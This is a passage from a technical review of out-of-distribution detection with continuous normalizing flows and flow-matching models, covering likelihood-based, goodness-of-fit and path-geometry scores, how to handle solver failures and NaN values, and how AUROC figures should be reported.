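3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every pixel. They set α to 0.4, so an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets noise of 0.16.
4. The flow scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood counts as OOD.

On a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. The lowest AUROC across ten pairs of datasets was 0.921. A variant discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength (with α = 0.1), and its AUROC against SVHN was 0.994. The only information in the flow's input was then the strength of the noise, which the similarity had already determined.

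The similarity λ alone reached 0.995 on this pair and matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs, so Kim and Yoon do not claim to improve on it. To test whether the flow can add something, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Combining these numbers with a flow trained on SVHN raised the AUROC to 0.82 against CIFAR-10. This was still much worse than the same flow's likelihood on the unaltered images, which reached 0.997.

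The experiments support the claim that entropy strongly influences flow likelihoods. They are weaker evidence that the method is a good detector, since a simpler score from the same features does about as well. The main results also come from layered flows. In a continuous flow, added noise would move the starting point of the solve, and we don't know how that would affect the difficulty of integrating the equation.

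### Testing whether the end point looks like noise

Bomatter and colleagues still apply a continuous flow to pixels but do not use the likelihood. Their method maps an image to the base distribution and checks whether the end point z looks like a draw from a standard Gaussian. The 3,072 coordinates of such a draw are independent and each follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, so a single image provides thousands of values to test.

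The first statistic, from Anderson and Darling, compares the sorted coordinates of z with the Gaussian distribution. The second measures the strength of each spatial frequency in z and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise and rises when z contains a regular pattern. The method ranks each statistic against its values on held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as the score.

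These tests can detect departures from a Gaussian that the radius does not show. A point whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 has a radius of exactly √D, but its coordinates clearly do not follow a Gaussian. Sorting the coordinates of a true Gaussian draw from smallest to largest leaves the first statistic unchanged but raises the second.

The AUROC results for continuous flows solved with dopri5 were:

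| Trained on | OOD data | Log-likelihood | Typicality of likelihood | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new method had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. The likelihood was better on Gaussian noise, at 1.00 against 0.91. The new method's lowest score was 0.60, on images with altered contrast.

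The method relies on the fact that an invertible flow cannot map two different distributions to the same Gaussian. A single unfamiliar image can still land on a point that looks like ordinary noise, and the 0.671 on CelebA suggests that many do. The detector also makes the opposite error, flagging images with large constant backgrounds, even when they come from CIFAR-10, because they keep a visible flat patch in z. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause.

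The method doesn't need the Jacobian trace, which saves computation and avoids the noise of Hutchinson's estimator. Errors along the path still affect the score, because it depends entirely on the end point. Cao and colleagues got weak results with end-point density, but those results may not apply here because that density depends only on the end point's radius.

### When low likelihood is a good signal

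Some OOD inputs do have low likelihoods. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) uses a flow-matching model to protect a classifier from being copied. An attacker without access to the training data can generate artificial queries, record the classifier's answers and train a substitute on them. FlowGuard blocks queries that have a low likelihood under the flow-matching model. It is intended for intrusion detection in energy networks, but the experiments use CIFAR-10.

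In one example, five real photographs had log-likelihoods between 8,479 and 16,886, and five queries from an attack called MAZE had log-likelihoods between −1,504 and −1,349. In the full test, with 200 attack queries and 200 real images per attack, the detector caught 96.5% of the MAZE queries and all of those from a second attack, DisGUIDE. The AUROCs were 0.92 for MAZE and 1.00 for DisGUIDE. At the chosen threshold, the detector also blocked 17% of the real images, which is a high rate for a filter in front of a working system.

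These results are compatible with the paradox. The generators are meant to produce queries that reveal the classifier's decisions, and that goal does not favor the smooth, simple images to which flows assign high likelihood. If the queries contain noise-like texture, they resemble the noisy CIFAR-10 images on which the likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00. This explanation is an inference, because Schwarzer and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the queries.

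They ran each condition once, on one dataset, and warn that an attacker who optimises queries against the density model could narrow the gap. More generally, Arvinte and colleagues found that someone can deliberately raise the likelihood a diffusion ODE assigns to an input.

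## Can the flow's behaviour on an input serve as the detection signal?

Solving the ODE for an input produces a likelihood and an end point, along with a path, a velocity at every step and a count of network calls. Several groups have tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the last three instead of the first two. This can work only if the flow behaves differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an ordinary flow often doesn't.

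### Training a flow to reveal extrapolation

Tsakonas and colleagues study conditional flows, where the unfamiliar input is the condition. Given an invalid condition, an ordinary flow still moves noise along a smooth path to a plausible output, so the user gets no warning. Their method, Diverging Flows, trains the model to take inefficient paths when the condition is invalid.

1. The algorithm takes a familiar condition c with its correct output x₁, draws noise x₀, and sets up the usual flow-matching training point and target velocity u = x₁ − x₀.
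2. It searches near c for an invalid condition c̃. The search follows the gradient that increases the velocity error, and changes no coordinate by more than a chosen radius ε.
3. The network predicts the velocity at the same point twice, v for c and ṽ for c̃.
4. The loss adds two penalties to the usual ‖v − u‖², where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|u-v\|-\|u-\tilde v\|+m_r\big)+\beta\max\big(0,\ d(u,v)-d(u,\tilde v)+m_c\big)$$

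If the margin m_r is 1 and the velocity error for c is 0.2, the first penalty becomes zero once the error for c̃ reaches 1.2. The second penalty works the same way for direction. Because each penalty is zero once its margin is met, neither pushes the velocities towards infinity.

When the model makes a prediction, the detector compares the path with even motion along the straight line between the path's own end points. The DOT score (divergence from optimal trajectory) adds up the gaps over N solver steps, averaged over the D coordinates:

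$$\mathrm{DOT}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big|\hat x^{(d)}_{t_i}-\big[(1-t_i)\,x_0^{(d)}+t_i\,\hat x_1^{(d)}\big]\Big|$$

For example, a one-dimensional path that goes from 0 through 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 1 differs from the evenly spaced positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 and 0, which add up to a score of 0.5.

The alarm threshold is set using the scores of held-out familiar conditions. With 999 of them and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. A new condition from the same distribution then passes at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits only false alarms. The share of unfamiliar conditions that the detector catches depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones.

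The tests compared the new training with an ordinary flow, and in two cases with an ensemble of three ordinary flows that flags a condition when their predictions disagree. The AUROC results were:

| Task | Unfamiliar condition | Ordinary flow, DOT | Ordinary flow, likelihood | Ensemble | Diverging Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating points on a spiral | Point off the spiral | 0.495 | 0.493 | – | 0.981 |
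| Predicting the next ten points | Point off the spiral | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Forecasting temperature maps | Artificial hot spot in a cold region | 0.599 | 0.512 | 0.863 | 0.991 |
| Turning digits into house numbers | Clothing | 0.527 | 0.529 | – | 0.955 |
| Turning digits into house numbers | Japanese characters | 0.513 | 0.516 | – | 0.860 |

The new training hardly affected the mean squared error of the temperature forecasts, which went from 0.00081 to 0.00082. The likelihood column measures the density of the model's own output, so it doesn't test how a density model scores unfamiliar data.

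The signal does not come from numerical error. The AUROC on clothing stayed between 0.954 and 0.956 with Euler's method, Heun's method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta, using either 25 or 50 steps.

Tsakonas and colleagues also prove that if a path's velocity differs from that of the straight line between its endpoints by a mean square of Δ, its mean squared acceleration is at least π²Δ. But the penalties compare ṽ with the training target u, which belongs to a different line. A field that moved every point rapidly in one wrong direction would satisfy the first penalty with straight paths and a DOT score of zero. The evidence that the trained models bend their paths therefore comes from the experiments.

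Detection depends heavily on the invalid conditions used in training. On the spiral forecasts, replacing the search with random points lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.662. For the temperature maps, using masked or distorted familiar maps as the invalid conditions gave an AUROC of only about 0.73. Detection also depends on the search radius. On the noisier of the two spirals, a radius of 0.01 left the supposedly invalid conditions among the valid ones, and the AUROC fell to 0.493. With a suitable radius, the signal also worked on inputs far outside the search region. The temperature model separated handwritten digits, clothing and pure noise from real maps with an AUROC of 1.000.

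### The shape of the path in the scoring direction

Cao and colleagues look for a detection signal in F5-TTS, the speech generator described earlier, which was not trained to provide one. The model takes a recording as a grid of frequencies over time, in which each speech sound occupies a few columns. Their Lagrangian sub-flow method hides the sound under test from the model's context, solves the equation for the whole recording in the scoring direction, and then follows only that sound's coordinates. To estimate the Jacobian trace, it sets the entries of Hutchinson's random vector to zero outside those coordinates, so that the score excludes density changes in the rest of the recording.

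Let x_S(1) be the recorded sound, x_S(0) the end point of its path in the base distribution, and v_S its velocity. The two geometric scores are

$$\mathrm{DISP}=\frac{\|x_S(1)-x_S(0)\|}{\int_0^1\|v_S(t)\|\,dt},\qquad \mathrm{COS}=\int_0^1\cos\big(x_S(t)-x_S(0),\ x_S(1)-x_S(0)\big)\,dt$$

DISP divides the distance between a path's end points by the path's length. COS averages how closely the direction of movement so far matches the overall direction. Both equal 1 for a straight path without reversals. A path that goes one unit right and then one unit up at constant speed has a DISP of 0.71 and a COS of 0.81. The hypothesis is that correctly pronounced sounds follow straighter paths.

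Each score also has a relative form. The method solves the equation again without telling the model which text the child was meant to read, and compares the two results. The AUROC for detecting mispronounced sounds was:

| Score | Absolute form | Relative form |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| End-point density | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| DISP | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| COS | 0.516 | 0.738 |

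The geometric scores beat the likelihood only in relative form, which measures how the path changes when the model is given the intended text. The shape of the path alone was almost useless for detection. An unconditional image flow has no text input, so relative scores cannot be computed for it in this way. The relative COS score also scored far below a detector based on speech recognition, which reached 0.915.

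A Gaussian example shows how path shape can fail as a detection signal. Suppose every coordinate of the data has mean zero and standard deviation 2, and flow matching has learned the ideal field. A path that starts at the base point z first shrinks to 0.894z and then grows to 2z. Every input except the exact centre therefore has the same DISP (0.83) and COS (0.2), even a hundred standard deviations out. The likelihood, however, falls steadily with distance from the centre.

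### Scores without integration

Some applications leave no time for a solve. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions per second, and its first filter has less than a microsecond to decide which ones to keep. Vaselli, Pierini and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a FAD*, trained a small flow by flow matching on 3.5 million events of known physics, each described by 57 numbers. They score an event x by the squared length of the velocity at the data end:

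$$\|f(x,1)\|^2$$

Intuitively, an unusual event needs a larger push to reach the base distribution. Computing the score takes one network call. A version with reduced numerical precision has an estimated delay of 315 nanoseconds on a programmable chip and would use about 6% of the chip's resources.

They compared this with a score they call "Flow ODE", and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of model used in earlier work on the same data. The AUROC on four simulated signals of new physics was:

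| Signal | One velocity | Flow ODE | VAE, retrained | VAE, earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Neutral boson, four leptons | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Charged boson | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Neutral boson, two tau leptons | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

A single velocity did nearly as well as Flow ODE on three signals and clearly worse on the fourth. Flow ODE takes two Euler steps towards the base and evaluates the Gaussian density there, but it leaves out the Jacobian trace, so it is not a full likelihood. Vaselli and colleagues report that more steps gave similar results in preliminary tests. A single velocity can therefore nearly match an end-point score, but how either compares with an accurate likelihood remains open. Vaselli and colleagues name data preparation and training as possible causes of the gap between the two autoencoders.

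At t = 1, the point on the training line is the data point itself and carries no information about the noise. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction of x₁ − x₀ is x₁. On familiar events, the ideal velocity is therefore x and the score is ‖x‖². Because the inputs are rescaled to mean zero, this score is the squared distance from the average event, which can be computed without a network. The actual network has two hidden layers of 16 units and cannot reproduce all 57 coordinates, so its score will differ. The squared distance would still be a natural baseline, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

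A distance from the average also misses unfamiliar inputs near the centre. In the earlier example with clusters at −1 and 1, the ideal velocity at the midpoint is 0, so the midpoint scores 0 while familiar inputs score about 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces DiffPath, which follows a diffusion model's ODE and combines the sizes of the network's outputs along the path into one number. The theory behind it implies that this number differs between familiar and unfamiliar data, but not which is higher, so DiffPath fits a density to the numbers from the training set and flags any input whose number is rare.

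Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, use many velocities but still no solve. They draw a straight line from random noise x₀ to the test image y, and compare the learned velocity at points on that line with the line's own direction:

$$t^2\,\big\|f\big((1-t)x_0+ty,\ t\big)-(y-x_0)\big\|^2$$

Apart from the weight t², this is the flow-matching training loss on the test image. The method combines the values from several noise points and times into a map of suspicious pixels. Its reported results are competitive on MVTec-AD and VisA, two collections of photographs of products with manufacturing defects. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) applies a related one-step score to tabular data.

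Chen, Moradi and colleagues split the expected mismatch into two parts. If p is the distribution of normal images and q that of the test images, the average for an ideal field is

$$\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2}D_q(t)+(1-t)^2J(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

D_q is the uncertainty that remains in recovering the test image from its noisy version, even when q is known. J measures how much the slopes of the log-densities of the noisy test and normal images differ, and is zero when q equals p. This split resembles the earlier split of the likelihood into entropy and misfit, and has the same weakness.

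Suppose the normal data have standard deviation 1 per coordinate and the test data 0.5, with the same mean. At t = 0.5, the normal data score 0.5 per coordinate, all of it from the uncertainty. The test data score 0.31, with 0.2 from the uncertainty and 0.11 from the difference between the distributions. The test data again look more normal than the normal data, and in this example they do so at every time between 0 and 1. The problem may be smaller for product photographs, since a defect changes only part of an otherwise familiar image.

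### Could solver effort or failure be a score?

An adaptive solver already counts its network calls (the number of function evaluations, or NFE) and rejected steps, so a score based on them would require no extra computation. A stiff or exploding equation should raise both counts, but no published experiment seems to have used NFE, rejected steps or solver failure to score out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to a continuous flow. The evidence for such a score comes from other neural ODEs and from how solvers work.

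Familiar inputs can also require more computation. *Neural Differential Equations for Single Image Super-resolution* (2020) used a neural ODE to sharpen 100 ordinary test images. The solver took seven steps on 12 of them, eight on 75 and nine on 13. The images that needed more steps also gained more from extra layers in a conventional network, so the step count partly reflected how hard an image was to sharpen. The count also took only three values, so many images had the same one.

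Small deliberate changes to an input can also alter the solver's behaviour. *AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed inputs so that neural ODEs needed much more computation, and these inputs also slowed other solvers and architectures. A slightly altered familiar image can therefore require a lot of computation. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) searched for small changes to MNIST digits that would make an adaptive solver choose different steps. With changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, the search succeeded on 98.9% of the digits for a classifier with standard training, and on 65% to 73% for classifiers trained to limit such effects.

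NFE also depends on the tolerance, more for some inputs than others. Suppose dopri5 needs 20 steps on a smooth but curved path and 50 on a stiff path where stability limits the step length. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100,000 makes the steps on the curved path about ten times shorter, so it needs about 200. The stiff path may still need little more than 50, which would reverse the ranking of the two inputs. If the solver handles a batch jointly, each input's NFE also depends on the other inputs in the batch.

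NFE can also stay low for a very unfamiliar input. In the linear field f = a·z from the first section, the estimated error and the relative tolerance both grow in proportion to z. The solver therefore takes almost the same steps for x = 3 and x = 300, although their exact log-densities are −2.7 and about −11,250. More generally, if the field is smooth away from the training data, the solver needs few function evaluations there, even if the result is meaningless.

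Outright failure should be a rarer and more specific signal, but it occurs on only some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier round-trip experiment with Glow, a layered flow, flagging infinite reconstructions would have caught every noise image but no SVHN images.

*Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025) describes a random diffusion process that runs until it reaches the data distribution, with no fixed end time. It proposes flagging an input when the average time to get there is too long. This time is a property of the process itself, so unlike the number of function evaluations (NFE), it should hardly change when the simulation uses smaller steps.

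Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, classify each image at up to 20 random solver tolerances and choose the class by vote, rejecting the image if too few of the results agree. On CIFAR-10, requiring all 20 to agree kept 92% of the natural images and let through 15% of the images that an attacker had altered to cause a misclassification. The attacker did not know about the defence.

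This is the nearest tested example of a detector based on solver behaviour, but it may not carry over to OOD detection. The attack makes the smallest change that causes a mistake, which probably leaves the image close to a boundary between classes, where a small numerical change can alter the predicted class. An OOD input need not be near a class boundary. In a density model, differences between results at different solver tolerances would mainly measure solver error, not how unfamiliar the input is.

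### Built-in and accidental signals

Diverging Flows produces a detection signal because its loss rewards one in every training run. Over three runs with different random seeds, the AUROC on temperature maps was 0.991 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Ordinary training does not reward a high NFE, a curved path or a large velocity on unfamiliar inputs. If these occur, they result from how a particular network extrapolates, and a different architecture, activation function or random seed could remove them.

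The usual remedies for instability can weaken NFE as a detection signal. The higher-derivative penalty described earlier, for example, lowers the NFE on familiar images. If it also smooths the field around unfamiliar inputs, a model retrained with it could lose the rise in NFE that marks those inputs, while its samples and average likelihood hardly change. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

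Accidental signals can still be strong. Tsakonas and colleagues trained ordinary diffusion models on their own data and applied a version of DiffPath that uses six path statistics. It scored 0.993 on the temperature maps, 0.991 on clothing and 0.929 on Japanese characters, slightly better than Diverging Flows. They argue that such detectors are poorly suited to flow matching because its paths are smoother. The near-chance DOT scores of ordinary flows are consistent with this, although DOT is only one of many possible path statistics. Refitting DiffPath's density after each training run would also adapt its threshold to the new model, but could not restore a signal that had disappeared.

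Building a detection signal into a density model would require invalid data points instead of invalid conditions. The signal might work only on inputs that resemble those points, as happened with the layered flow trained to give SVHN a low likelihood.

Numerical instability could also get worse. Diverging Flows deliberately makes the field change sharply at the edge of the familiar conditions. In a density model, that sharp change would occur where an OOD input starts its path in the scoring direction, and it might make the equation stiff or strongly expanding there. This is an inference, but too strong a penalty did hurt detection in the temperature experiments, where raising the weight β of the direction penalty from 0.1 to 5 lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.765. Tsakonas and colleagues suspect that the stronger penalty disrupts the smoothness that a stable solve needs.

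## How should a detector handle solver failures?

Any detector built on a continuous flow needs an explicit rule for inputs whose solve fails. Without one, the default NaN handling in its language and libraries determines how it treats those inputs.

### How a failed solve becomes a wrong decision

A detector that flags inputs with a log-likelihood below a threshold will miss any input whose solve ended in NaN. Sourceware's *Infinity and NaN* explains that NaN is unordered, so it is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than any number. In the cubic example, the input 10 has an exact log-density of −9.12, which should raise an alarm at a threshold of −7. But the Euler solver returned NaN, and "NaN < −7" is false, so the input passes.

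Schwarzer and colleagues flag queries whose likelihood falls below a range set on legitimate ones. If coded literally, that rule would let a query with a NaN likelihood through to the classifier it protects. The program should instead accept an input only if its log-likelihood is at or above the threshold, which would flag NaN as well. Positive infinity would still pass, so the program should first check that the end point and the accumulated trace are both finite.

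NaN also spreads through most calculations that use it. If the threshold is the mean of the validation scores minus two standard deviations, one failed validation input turns the threshold into NaN, and the first rule then never raises an alarm. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes a typicality score that could fail in the same way. It compares each input's negative log-likelihood with an entropy estimate, the average negative log-likelihood over the validation data. A single NaN in that average would make every later score NaN.

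NumPy puts NaN values last in both ascending and descending order. A failed input with a NaN log-likelihood therefore ranks as the most likely input in an ascending sort and the least likely in a descending sort.

Replacing a NaN with a number gives the input an arbitrary score. PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num* uses zero by default. A CIFAR-10 image at three bits per dimension has a log-likelihood of about −6,400, so an input scored at zero would look far more normal than that image. In Schwarzer and colleagues' example, the real photographs scored above 8,000 and the attack queries below −1,300, so zero falls between the two groups. Clipping is no safer. If one coordinate of a 3,072-dimensional end point explodes and the program clips it to 5, that coordinate lowers the base log-density by only 12.5, or about 0.006 bits per dimension.

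Some code replaces non-finite values inside the solver. Snyk's *torchdiffeq. impl.rk common. runge kutta step* shows an altered version of torchdiffeq that sets NaN and positive infinity in the state to zero before each step, prints a message and continues. For a continuous flow, zero is the most probable value of each coordinate under the base distribution. If the accumulated trace has failed too, the reset also discards the total accumulated so far.

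An exception makes a solver failure visible, but it can also discard the results for the whole batch. If each input independently has a 1% chance of failing, only 37% of batches of 100 contain no failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a program that skips failed batches loses about 63% of its data.

### One detector, several AUROCs

Suppose, hypothetically, that the solver fails on 30% of OOD inputs and on no familiar ones, and that the AUROC is 0.60 among the inputs that get a score. If the detector ranks every failure as more anomalous than any familiar input, the AUROC over all inputs rises to 0.72. If it ranks every failure as less anomalous, the AUROC falls to 0.42.

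Dropping the failures gives an AUROC of 0.60, but this excludes the 30% of OOD inputs for which the detector gave no answer. Treating failures as the most anomalous scores ranks each failed OOD input above every familiar one, so the AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72. Treating them as the most normal scores gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42, which is worse than chance.

Familiar inputs can fail too. Let q be the share of OOD inputs that fail, r the share of familiar inputs that fail, and A the AUROC among the rest. Counting a pair of failures as a tie, the "anomalous" policy gives

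$$q(1-r) + \frac{qr}{2} + (1-q)(1-r)A$$

The "normal" policy replaces the first term with r(1 − q), so the two policies always differ by exactly q − r. With r = 2%, the results are:

| Policy for failed solves | No familiar input fails | 2% of familiar inputs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Treat them as anomalous | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Treat them as normal | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Count each one as an error | 0.42 | 0.41 |

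The AUROC hardly changes under the "anomalous" policy, but the detector now has a false alarm rate of at least 2% at any threshold. If the user permits 5%, the likelihood threshold can add only 3 percentage points. Some applications permit far less than 5%. Vaselli and colleagues, for example, evaluate their particle-collision filter at one false alarm per 100,000 events. If every solver failure raised an alarm, a solver that failed on one familiar event in 10,000 would produce ten times that rate.

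A reported AUROC therefore means little without the failure rates on both datasets and an account of how failures were handled. Medical researchers have the same problem with unreadable scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) recommends reporting unreadable results separately and counting each one as an error when calculating accuracy. It cites an analysis of heart scans in which this policy gave an area under the curve of 0.93, while the other policies gave 0.96 to 0.99. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 vessels could not be evaluated, and including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66%.

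Dropping failures isn't always misleading. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the heart-scan studies with a model of the missing results, and its estimates were close to those from simple exclusion. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, point out that a missing result carries information if the reason it is missing is related to the condition under test. This is probably true of solver failures, because an OOD input is more likely to enter a region that training did not shape. Stahlmann and colleagues also warn that counting every failure as an error can bias the estimate. For a flow, an estimate made that way is best reported alongside the others as a pessimistic figure.

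### A checking procedure

The checks below are meant to catch numerical errors that produce no NaN or exception. No published protocol for continuous-flow detectors seems to combine them, but most of the checks have a precedent.

1. **Solve each input separately.** Inputs in a joint batch share a step size and an error estimate, so one input's score can depend on its neighbours. Running the inputs one at a time is slow, because torchdiffeq's Python loop adds a fixed overhead to every step, as Berry and colleagues note. Lienen and Günnemann measured 3.4 milliseconds per step for a continuous flow, not counting the network. At 20 steps each, 1,000 separate solves would spend 68 seconds on overhead. Their library torchode keeps the batch but steps each input independently, at 1.5 milliseconds per step. Separate solves remove errors caused by other inputs, but not errors in an input's own solve.

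2. **Record the solver's status and the number of function evaluations (NFE).** With its "throw" option switched off, Diffrax's *diffeqsolve* returns a result for each input instead of raising an exception for the whole batch. It stops after 4,096 steps by default. SciML's *Solution Handling* lists separate codes for too many iterations and for a step below the permitted minimum. The first suggests stiffness, while the second is more typical of a path that escapes to infinity. A status of "success" means only that the solver reached the end. Diffrax uses constant steps unless the user chooses otherwise, so it can report success without having estimated any error.

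3. **Repeat the solve at a tighter tolerance and in double precision.** A score that changes was not accurate to begin with. *InfoCNF* (2019), which trains a class-conditional continuous flow, evaluated its CIFAR-10 models at tolerances from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ and found the same average likelihoods throughout. A detector needs this comparison for each input, since an average over familiar images can hide a large error on an unfamiliar one. Double precision matters because Grathwohl and colleagues found that very small tolerances run into rounding error. With a fixed-step solver, the equivalent check is to halve the step. Rehman and colleagues note that such solvers systematically overestimate the likelihoods of flow-matching models, which could make OOD inputs look more normal. Agreement between two solves shows that the numerical answer has settled, but not that the density is a sensible one.

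4. **Measure the round-trip error.** *Learning Lattice Quantum Field Theories with Equivariant Continuous Flows* (2022) sends base points through the flow and back, and records the largest deviation. The error falls as the number of steps grows, faster for fourth-order Runge–Kutta than for Euler, until rounding sets a floor. A detector should start from the test input instead, because paths from ordinary base points never visit the regions where OOD inputs begin. The check can miss an end-point error that the return trip shrinks, and it can raise a false alarm where scoring contracts distances.

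5. **Repeat the trace estimate with new noise.** Cao and colleagues report that users of Hutchinson's estimator usually average fewer than ten noise vectors. Suppose four solves with different vectors give log-likelihoods with a standard deviation of 60. Their mean then has a standard error of 30, so an input 20 units from the threshold has no reliable decision. The noise must stay fixed within each solve, as in FFJORD. Otherwise, according to *PSA*, a debugging guide on the Julia language's forum, an adaptive solver can shrink its step until it fails, which says nothing about the input. Repeating the estimate cannot reveal errors that all the solves share, such as a wrong path.

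6. **Test inputs moved outward by known amounts.** Take a familiar input x and the training mean m, and score m + k(x − m) for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. This locates the distance at which NFE jumps, the solver fails or repeated solves start to disagree. It can also expose a false peak. In the cubic example, it would have shown the Euler density rising between x = 2 and x = 4.472, where the exact density falls. A real density can also have several peaks, so a rise calls for a more accurate solve before anyone blames the solver. The test covers only the directions chosen, and many OOD images differ from the training data in other ways.

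If one score takes 100 network calls, the full procedure takes about 1,000: the original 100, about 400 to repeat the score with dopri5 at a tolerance 1,000 times tighter, 100 for the return trip, and 400 for four new noise vectors. A sensible compromise is to record status and NFE for every input, and to run the other checks only on a random sample and on inputs close to the threshold.

All six checks can miss a smooth wrong answer. The likelihood paradox is the clearest case, because any accurate solver gives the same misleading likelihood. Only tests on labelled OOD data can reveal such errors, and those tests provide little evidence about kinds of data they don't include.

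*PSA* advises users to tighten the tolerance first, then try a solver for stiff equations, and then suspect the model. In ordinary scientific work, the last step usually means finding a mistake in the equation, but a trained flow may not have one. If several accurate solvers all fail on an OOD input, the learned field may send that input to infinity.

### Do published detectors report failures?

No published paper on a continuous-flow detector seems to report how often the solver failed or a fallback rule for failed solves. The solver may never have failed in those experiments, or the code may have handled failures silently, and we can't tell which from an AUROC alone. The closest measurements come from Behrmann and colleagues and from Hong and colleagues, who counted infinite reconstructions in layered flows.

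Evidence from medicine suggests that a guideline alone doesn't ensure good reporting. The field's standard for reporting diagnostic studies explicitly includes how often inconclusive results occurred and how the researchers handled them. Yet Stahlmann and colleagues cite a review in which only a third of studies reported this information adequately.

### When should the detector abstain?

A detector can have a third answer, "no score", and pass the input to a person or a slower method. Whether that is better than raising an alarm depends on how common OOD inputs are. If π is their share of all inputs, the probability that a failed input is OOD is

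$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi) r}$$

At the earlier rates of q = 30% and r = 2%, the solver fails fifteen times as often on OOD inputs as on familiar ones. But if only 1% of inputs are OOD, they account for just 13% of failures, so most alarms from failed solves would be false. If 10% of inputs are OOD, they account for 63%. Abstaining suits the first situation, provided someone can review the rejected inputs. Treating failure as an alarm is safer when a missed OOD input would be dangerous and nobody can review it.

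Before making either decision, the detector should solve the input again more accurately, since this can succeed on stiff inputs where the first solve failed. The second solve needs a limit on NFE, because one input could otherwise occupy the system for a very long time. The detector should apply the same limit when it sets its threshold, so that the measured false-alarm rate includes the inputs that reach the limit.

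### Cheaper alternatives to a full solve

A distance check before the flow can catch extreme inputs without any risk of solver failure. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-m)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data. For a small colour image this takes about 9.4 million multiplications, usually less than one call of an image network. The threshold can be loose, rejecting perhaps one familiar input in 1,000, because the check only has to remove inputs so far out that the solve is unlikely to be useful. It misses unfamiliar inputs near the mean, such as the midpoint between two clusters, where the equation can be very stiff.

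If the distance is measured on good classifier features, the flow may add little. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, similarity to the training images was enough alone to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.995. Anyone who combines a distance check with a flow should therefore also report the result of the distance check alone.

Another option keeps the trained vector field but drops the solver. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) monitors robots with a flow-matching model that runs from observations to noise. It takes a single step from the observation O and uses the squared length of the end point as its score:

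$$\|O + f(O, 0)\|^2$$

This takes one network call and cannot run into step-size underflow. According to the paper, familiar observations should land near draws from a standard Gaussian. However, if training pairs observations with noise at random, the ideal velocity at the data end is −O, so the step lands exactly at the origin. The score then measures how far the network departs from that ideal. This departure may well be larger on unfamiliar observations, but it is not a likelihood.

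A layered flow is the better choice when the detector needs a density with a fixed amount of computation, because it scores each input in one pass through a set number of layers. *Efficient Regression-Based Training of Normalizing Flows for Boltzmann Generators* (2025) notes that the integration scheme can affect how accurate a continuous flow's likelihood is, and trains layered flows by regression for molecular models. In image classification, Cook and colleagues trained Glow, a layered flow, on classifier features, and it compared well with other detectors. With CIFAR-10 as training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.961 on SVHN, compared with 0.886 for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, it scored 0.859, slightly below the best competitor's 0.884.

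The classifier that supplies the features can matter more than the type of flow. Cook and colleagues found that detection depended little on the flow's architecture, but changing the ImageNet classifier raised the AUROC on iNaturalist from 0.818 to 0.922. A designer can therefore choose a layered flow for its numerical behaviour. A Residual Flow is numerically safer than Glow, though Cook and colleagues note that it is slower to train. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length, as they do, may also help numerically, because no input can then lie arbitrarily far from the training data.
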